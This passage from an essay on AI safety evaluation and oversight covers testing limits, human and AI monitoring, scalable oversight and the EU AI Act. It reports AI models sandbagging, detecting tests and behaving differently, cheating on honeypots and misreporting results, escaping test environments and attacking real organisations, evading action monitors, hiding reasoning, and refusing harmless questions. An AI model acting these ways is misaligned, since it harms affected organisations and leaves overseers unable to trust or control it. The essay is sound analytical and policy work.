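In November, METR introduced longer tasks, which restored some headroom for measuring more capable models. The essay predicts that this headroom will disappear quickly, and that if progress continues at its early-2026 rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

Researchers can also test models on problems that nobody has solved, which removes the upper limit on the ability a test can measure. But a published solution may enter the next model's training data, so researchers can fairly compare only models that try the same problem at the same time. Success in mathematics is also poor evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

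### The cost of human baselines

The essay estimates that timing two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks for METR would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of task the best model can complete doubles every 3.6 months, tasks would have to be ten times as long a year later to be equally demanding. Timing them would then take 32,000 hours and cost more than $10 million.

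A large AI company could afford that, but spending more would not shorten each attempt. One person needs eight working weeks for a 320-hour task. A year later, with tasks of 3,200 hours, a single attempt would take about a year and a half, and by then the models that METR wanted to measure would be long out of date.

The human figures are also less certain for longer tasks, because fewer people finish them. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's estimates of time horizons by 28% to 47%. Kinniment and colleagues report that on coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, so human performance is not much use as an upper limit for models that exceed it.

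### How hard the testers try

A model's test score depends on its settings, its tools and the skill of whoever writes its instructions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on groups of questions that most people find easy, and varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. The share of groups that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got entirely right rose from 35% at low effort to 68% at maximum effort. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, it rose from 8% with no reasoning to 45% at high effort. Each model's weights were the same at both settings, so a tester who used only the lower one would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

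The conclusion that a model can't do something is only as reliable as the testers' effort to make it do so. They have to try about as hard as the most determined user will, and that user may have months to try and better tools than the testers.

Testers also have to consider sandbagging, which O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness* as a model underperforming on a capability test to seem less dangerous. METR looked for this in GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and also caught it cheating many times. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and monitored the model gave METR further confidence. The review was a success, but it depended on readable reasoning, which OpenAI says it can rely on less and less.

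### Rare failures

A high average score is weak evidence about rare failures, because it counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally. An agent that completes 970 of 1,000 jobs correctly scores 97% whether it made 30 typing errors or made 29 and deleted a customer's database.

Even when the mistakes are of the same kind, a model with a good average score can be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times and used the results to calculate how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 right only 86% of the time on average.

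Small differences in average scores became large on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time, a gap of 6.6 points. On the stricter measure, they scored 92.4% and 63.0%, a gap of 29.4 points. A few points of Opus 5.5's shortfall came from refusals to answer harmless questions.

The best models' mistakes cluster on particular questions, so these models got all 16 answers right more often than they would have if their mistakes were scattered at random. With random mistakes, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$ of the time. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, though they rarely failed the other three. A tester who tried only those three would have thought the models reliable.

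The results understate how well models do on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misinterpreting images, which matters less for an agent that works with text. Individual volunteers answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores.

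For a serious failure, testers want to see no cases at all. The formula for implant trials with no complications, $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, applies here too, with $q$ as the highest failure rate that $n$ clean trials leave possible at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-q) \approx -3$. When $q$ is small, $\ln(1-q)$ is very close to $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures still possible in a million uses |
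|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. A popular chatbot handles a million requests in well under an hour, so it could still fail many times a day even after 10,000 trials without a failure.

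The rule also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers run 100 questions 100 times each and see no failures. They have 10,000 runs, but if the model's behaviour depends entirely on the question, they have only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. Testers therefore learn more from new situations than from repeats. The rule covers only failures that users meet by chance. Someone who searches for an input that makes the model misbehave can find it even if ordinary users almost never would.

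### Days for work that takes weeks

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from months previously. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

Automation helps with part of safety testing. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes eight hours, 1,000 copies working in parallel can finish in ten days. But if a person spends ten minutes reading the record of each run, that takes 5,000 hours, or about three months for a team of ten. Testers with less time must read only a sample or have another AI read the records.

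Some tests can't be sped up with more computers. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people with and without an AI model do tasks, such as laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. This measures danger more directly than any quiz, but one such study took months.

Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing body, describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded organisation to test models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be enough to complete the 30,000 runs, but not for people to read them all or to carry out most uplift studies. Taylor compares today's testing to inspecting a computer chip only at the end of the production line. Chip makers instead measure after each step, so they learn which step went wrong while they can still correct it. Testing a model repeatedly during training would give testers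 more time without delaying the release, provided the company gave them access early enough.

### Models that recognise a test

Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed this awareness 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for experimental models that had undergone more reinforcement learning. Some wrote about what "the grader wants" and searched for files with names like "grader.py". Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced the awareness and decreased when they added to it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) stated that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether models behave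 as their developers intend.

The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

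Hsu and Arnesen then looked for the reason. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect. Its success rate rose when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was false. The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, an agent that thinks it is in a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

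A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems at first to contradict this, but its result fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation quite well. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The drop fits the explanation because the line mentions behaviour, and so reveals the purpose of the test as well as its existence.

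The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it illustrates how a test can make a model look better behaved than it is. Across all of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring, and peralice had the impression that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often. A company that looked only at the honeypot results would conclude that it had mostly eliminated the cheating.

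Tests can thus make a model look worse or better than it is in real use, depending on what the model takes the test to be about. Testers could correct for this error if it were constant, but it varies between models. OpenAI has sensibly started to track the gap between test results and real use directly. However, this requires records of real use, which are available only after people have started using the model. The records are also useful mainly for common decisions. If a failure happens once in a million tasks and can't be undone, a company can't wait for enough cases to compare.

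### Closing the evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in pre-release tests and in the real world. Hsu and Arnesen measured part of this gap for one kind of decision. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier models are exposing the limits of today's testing systems and of how the United States governs emerging risks. Osborne and Barez of Oxford University call for better measurement tools in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026).

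Taylor proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish a set of tests alongside its classified ones, starting with biological defence, child safety and tracing where content came from. Federal agencies could then demand evidence from those tests before buying a system. Critics object that publishing a test shows people how to evade it. Taylor replies that people trust government encryption algorithms because governments publish them and let anyone attack them.

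The comparison with encryption is limited because an encryption algorithm stays the same after publication, whereas developers may train the next model on published test questions, on purpose or by accident, and the model may later recognise them. For this reason, Google released 112 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and kept the rest private. A public body could similarly publish its methods and some examples but keep most of the questions secret.

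Governments have become much more involved in testing. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or similar organisation that tests models, following Britain and the United States in 2023. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release (Carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, 2026). The agreements give testers access they previously lacked, but don't guarantee them enough time. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned policymakers that monitoring is advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

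Companies also now use several kinds of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour. These methods have different weaknesses, so one may catch a fault that another misses. For example, monitoring real work avoids the problem of unrealistic tests but may catch a fault only after it has done damage.

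A safety case is a structured argument, with such evidence supporting each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long required safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments that an AI developer could make, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy. As models approach the maximum scores on tests meant to show inability, developers will have to rely more on the other arguments. METR's checklist for GPT-5 was a modest step towards a safety case, because OpenAI had to state facts on which the test results depended. Developers who write a safety case have to state their assumptions, but the argument still has a gap wherever evidence is missing, for example if nobody knows whether the model recognised that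 it was being tested.

### Tests written by AI

Safety testing might speed up along with capability if AI could write good tests, and AI already does some of this work well. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to generate conversations and fake tool results that might provoke another model into misbehaving. If the second model refuses, or its output mentions that it seems to be in a test, the first can rewind the conversation and try something else. This lets testers explore far more situations than they could write by hand, but rewinding doesn't help when a model detects the test and its output doesn't mention it.

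AI is also good at grading answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, one of Google's models graded every response against a reference answer. A competitor's model then checked the responses marked wrong and rated only 3% of them as possibly acceptable. In peralice's experiments, the automated grader outperformed a person's quick reading. It flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, which peralice at first took for a bug, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

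Deciding what to test is harder for AI models. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by models' poor performance on such open-ended tasks. Developers improve models largely by training them on work that a program can grade, and no program can yet check whether a new test measures the right thing.

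People also find it hard to write good test questions. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 groups of human-written questions and dropped 64 because too many volunteers got the original question wrong. They then dropped another 115, nearly half of what was left, for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the problem. If an AI produced a thousand tests overnight, people would have to do similar checks on a much larger scale. Developers could find out whether the effort was worthwhile by planting known faults in a model and comparing how many of those faults AI-written and human-written tests detect in the same number of hours.

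## Human supervision of AI systems and supervision by other AI

Tests before release cannot rule out rare failures, so somebody also has to watch AI agents while they work. One common arrangement puts a person "in the loop", meaning the agent needs that person's approval before it acts. Psychologists studied this kind of work in radar operators, pilots and airport screeners long before AI agents existed.

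### Attention and the habit of approving

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment modelled on the work of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching pictures of jumbled objects for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

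A machine's advice can make people worse at monitoring a system. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with one responded correctly to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to point out. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

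Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the supposed AI rating was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

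Someone who reviews an agent's work spends hours looking for rare errors, and reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Making the agent more reliable therefore reduces undetected errors by a smaller factor than it reduces total errors. At the miss rates Wolfe found, a reviewer would let through 3.5 errors per 100 pieces of work from an agent that errs half the time, and 0.3 from one that errs 1% of the time. The second agent makes 50 times fewer errors, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only about twelvefold.

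### What a person in the loop can check

A person can usefully check a single action whose effects are clear beforehand, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account, but large numbers of agents produce far more actions than one person can readily check. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems in 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Reading each one for ten seconds would take a person 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Checking agents one at a time also reveals little about what they do together, because steps such as one agent posting a note and another reading it don't look dangerous individually.

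Timing also matters. A faulty choice gets harder to undo as agents build on it, but a developer who steps in too early may not know enough to decide. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that agents pause before consequential decisions, at points where a person has enough information and can still change the outcome. The paper also proposes studies to compare such pauses with continuous monitoring and later review, but there are no measurements yet to support its argument.

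Reviewers may become less able to judge. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who stop doing hands-on work can lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase they need to find errors in it.

An AI monitor can read everything and pass only suspicious cases to a human reviewer, but false alarms limit how much this helps. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor raises 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of their targets when targets were that rare. If the reviewer missed the same share, the monitor and the reviewer together would catch about 66 of the 100 harmful actions.

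### Debate, critique and weak teachers

If people can't keep up with AI capabilities, supervision might still keep pace by relying more on AI. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight and have tried several versions of it.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Suppose a model supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, too long for the judge to check. The opponent asks what the argument has established by step 500. If that claim is false, the first half contains an error; otherwise the second half does. Ten such questions narrow the search to a single step, which the judge can check. This works only if the argument divides into checkable steps and the opponent can tell which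 claims are false.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 60% correctly without help and 88% after a debate, while AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked. On other tasks, judges often did about as well answering on their own. This is a serious limitation because a supervisor may have all the relevant code and still not understand it.

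In AI critique, one model points out faults in another model's work and a person decides whether they are real. OpenAI trained such a critic for computer code in 2024. Trainers preferred its critiques to those written by people in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code. The critic also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

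Weak-to-strong training deals with a different problem, which is how to teach a model that already knows more than its teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in 2023 by using a small model as a stand-in for the human teacher. They trained a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the difference in performance the large model recovered:

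$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak teacher} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A share of zero means that the student copied its teacher, and a share of one means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the difference with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the model for confidence in its own answers. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is closer to what developers need, the share was only about 10%.

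In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents a research problem on AI supervision. Human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance difference between two small models after a week, and the agents reached 97% in five more days. But their method produced no statistically significant gain on a full-sized Claude model. AI can thus speed up research on supervision when a program can score the results, but high scores on small models may not carry over to full-sized ones.

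### How success falls with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much more capable a model can be than its supervisor before supervision fails. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", who supervises, and a "Houdini", who tries to get past the Guard, and scored both with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's score is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

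$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same score as Houdini has an even chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model has separate scores as Guard and as Houdini in each game. It also has a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In theory, skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises with general capability, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. The role with the steeper rise gains more from extra capability.

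The last column below gives the Guard's estimated chance of success with the best available chain of supervisors when the Houdini's general score is 400 points higher.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
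| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7%, though the most promising result, is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Debate's advantage is that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid their faults better.

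A chain of supervisors divides a large capability gap into smaller ones. People trust a weak model, which supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and every link must hold. Suppose the whole gap is $\Delta$ points, the chain has $n$ equal links, and supervising is easier than evading by $a$ points when the two sides are equally capable. If capability helps both sides equally, the whole chain succeeds with probability

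$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Links | Supervisor's advantage of 400 points | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

When supervisors have a 400-point advantage, adding intermediate supervisors helps up to a point, after which the risk from extra links outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. Even the best chain in this example fails two times in three. Without an advantage, each added link makes failure more likely, so a chain can only extend an advantage that supervisors already have.

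Engels and colleagues also consider what happens when a company has to repeat the process for each generation of models. If each attempt fails with probability $q$, and attempts come at intervals of $\tau$, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \tau \, \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With a 10% risk, this is 3.3 years if a new generation arrives every six months and 1.6 years if one arrives every three months. The formula assumes that a single failure is permanent. Under this formula, slower releases give people more time, but they make each release safer only if people use that time to reduce $q$.

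These figures are not forecasts for real companies, because the models were instructed to play a part, the games were much simpler than real work, and a model's popularity on Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of its capability. The finding that the outcome depends heavily on the task is more useful, because developers can look for tasks in which supervisors have the advantage.

### Supervisors that share the same flaws

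All these schemes are vulnerable if the supervisor and the supervised model make the same mistakes. Most frontier models learn from similar data by similar methods. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, 1% of faults get past both. That rises to 5% if the second monitor misses half of the faults the first one misses. A monitor that is a copy of the agent might even deliberately let the agent's misbehaviour through.

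In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed using a weaker model as the monitor, one not capable enough to plot against its developers, and having people use their limited time to review the outputs it found most suspicious. However, a weaker monitor brings back the capability gap. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI that lag behind the models they watch. If a company uses a copy of the agent as the monitor instead, it can plant known faults among the real work and see whether the copy reports them.

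Another response is to use different kinds of evidence. A tool that measures network traffic doesn't interpret language, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. In two of the 2026 incidents, the alert came from ordinary security monitoring.

### Detection and response in the incidents of 2026

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 11 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were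 responsible, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

The software raised an alert two weeks before the attack, but people misjudged what it meant. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since required that staff receive an alert within 30 minutes and that work pause automatically if a problem remains unresolved. The rule would help when nobody responds, but it may not prevent the same misjudgement as in June, when somebody responded and decided that the test could continue.

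OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident. It had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. If the company is right, it had the means of oversight but did not use them. However, it is easier to show that a monitor catches an incident once people know what to look for.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside inquiry in which two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI for six days. At eight hours a day, the three would have had 144 hours in total, too few to read all the agents' messages even at ten seconds each. Investigators need AI for this work, but in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Alan Chan called the tools they used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

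Anthropic did not look for such incidents in its own evaluations until OpenAI disclosed one. It then scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. That is about one record in 35,000, so reading a small sample would probably have missed them. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, also lists Meta's models among those that escaped test environments, but gives few details.

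The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. These actions continued from 25 July until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

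AISI responded quickly but took up to three days to detect the problem, because the exercise had no real-time monitoring. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. Reviewers can catch such attempts, especially when they are responsible for the code and have reason to distrust strangers. AISI concluded that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It added real-time monitoring and resumed most evaluations about two months after the incident, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

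Telling the people affected can take longer than detecting an incident or responding to it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't look for damage or warn the people whose data it holds, even if the AI company has already stopped the agent.

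These cases do not show how often agents misbehave, because they come mostly from tests with safeguards turned off and from organisations that chose to publish. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious. Such logs could show whether detection is getting faster.

### The UK warning on monitoring

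In May 2026 AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, warned that these methods depended on properties of current models that were likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text. It identified more than twenty ways this could happen.

On 2 December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening". Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

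*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

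Monitoring actions alone has become less reliable too. AISI instructed models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the environment with the weakest protections, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes were at most about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

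The experts AISI interviewed in May disagreed about whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm. The results support those who doubt it where protection is weak and escape is simple, but are more encouraging where a model has to do something elaborate. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. AISI also reported in May that developers do not routinely track many of the properties monitoring depends on, so some of the decline could go unnoticed.

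## How law and company rules follow AI

The third premise, that rules develop even more slowly, is the easiest to test because legislatures publish the dates of their proposals and laws. The European Union's AI Act has the longest record.

### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications. Models with many possible uses did not fit this scheme. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) notes that the draft did not define general-purpose AI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators wrote a chapter on general-purpose models and were still arguing over it in the last weeks of negotiation in December 2023.

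The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. By then GPT-4 was more than three years old, and the best models' time horizon had risen from 4 minutes to at least 12 hours.

The rules for high-risk systems take effect even later. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards that companies could follow to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In 2026 legislators therefore postponed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues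 that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem.

EU legislators can move faster than this. They passed the postponement about seven months after the Commission proposed it. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a practice that was obviously harmful and that few people defended. The ban applies from December 2026, less than a year after the chatbot Grok caused a scandal by producing such images.

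### First uses of the new powers

The Commission used its powers over general-purpose models within four weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in late August the Commission demanded information from some leading developers about how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate models itself, order changes to them, take them off the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

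OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the incidents in which their agents attacked outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

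The Commission also depends on what companies tell it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models reached RubyGems, a public software library. An open letter that Uuk summarises says the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

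### Whether the Act covers testing

The attacks happened during internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. An agent's unplanned escape from a laboratory fits that definition poorly.

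The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replies that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. It is unclear how powers to restrict or recall a product apply to a model that nobody can buy.

Whether the AI Act covers models used only inside a company matters because OpenAI's own report said that such a model, built for research, had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover these models. One argument rests on Recital 97, an explanatory passage that exempts a developer's own model from the duties if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or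 service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. A model that helps build the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, and breaking into another company's systems arguably affects people's rights. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the arguments on each side and calls the question open. The Commission could also avoid the question by treating a model's escape as evidence that the company had assessed its risks badly.

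### Compute thresholds

Legislators wanted the strictest duties to fall on the most capable models, but nobody can measure a model's capability before it is trained. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take, so legislators used that as a stand-in. Under the EU AI Act, a model that took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same figure.

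When EU negotiators settled on a training compute threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations in December 2023, it covered GPT-4, at about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, and few other models. The higher figure was meant for the next generation of models, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as a threshold that should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

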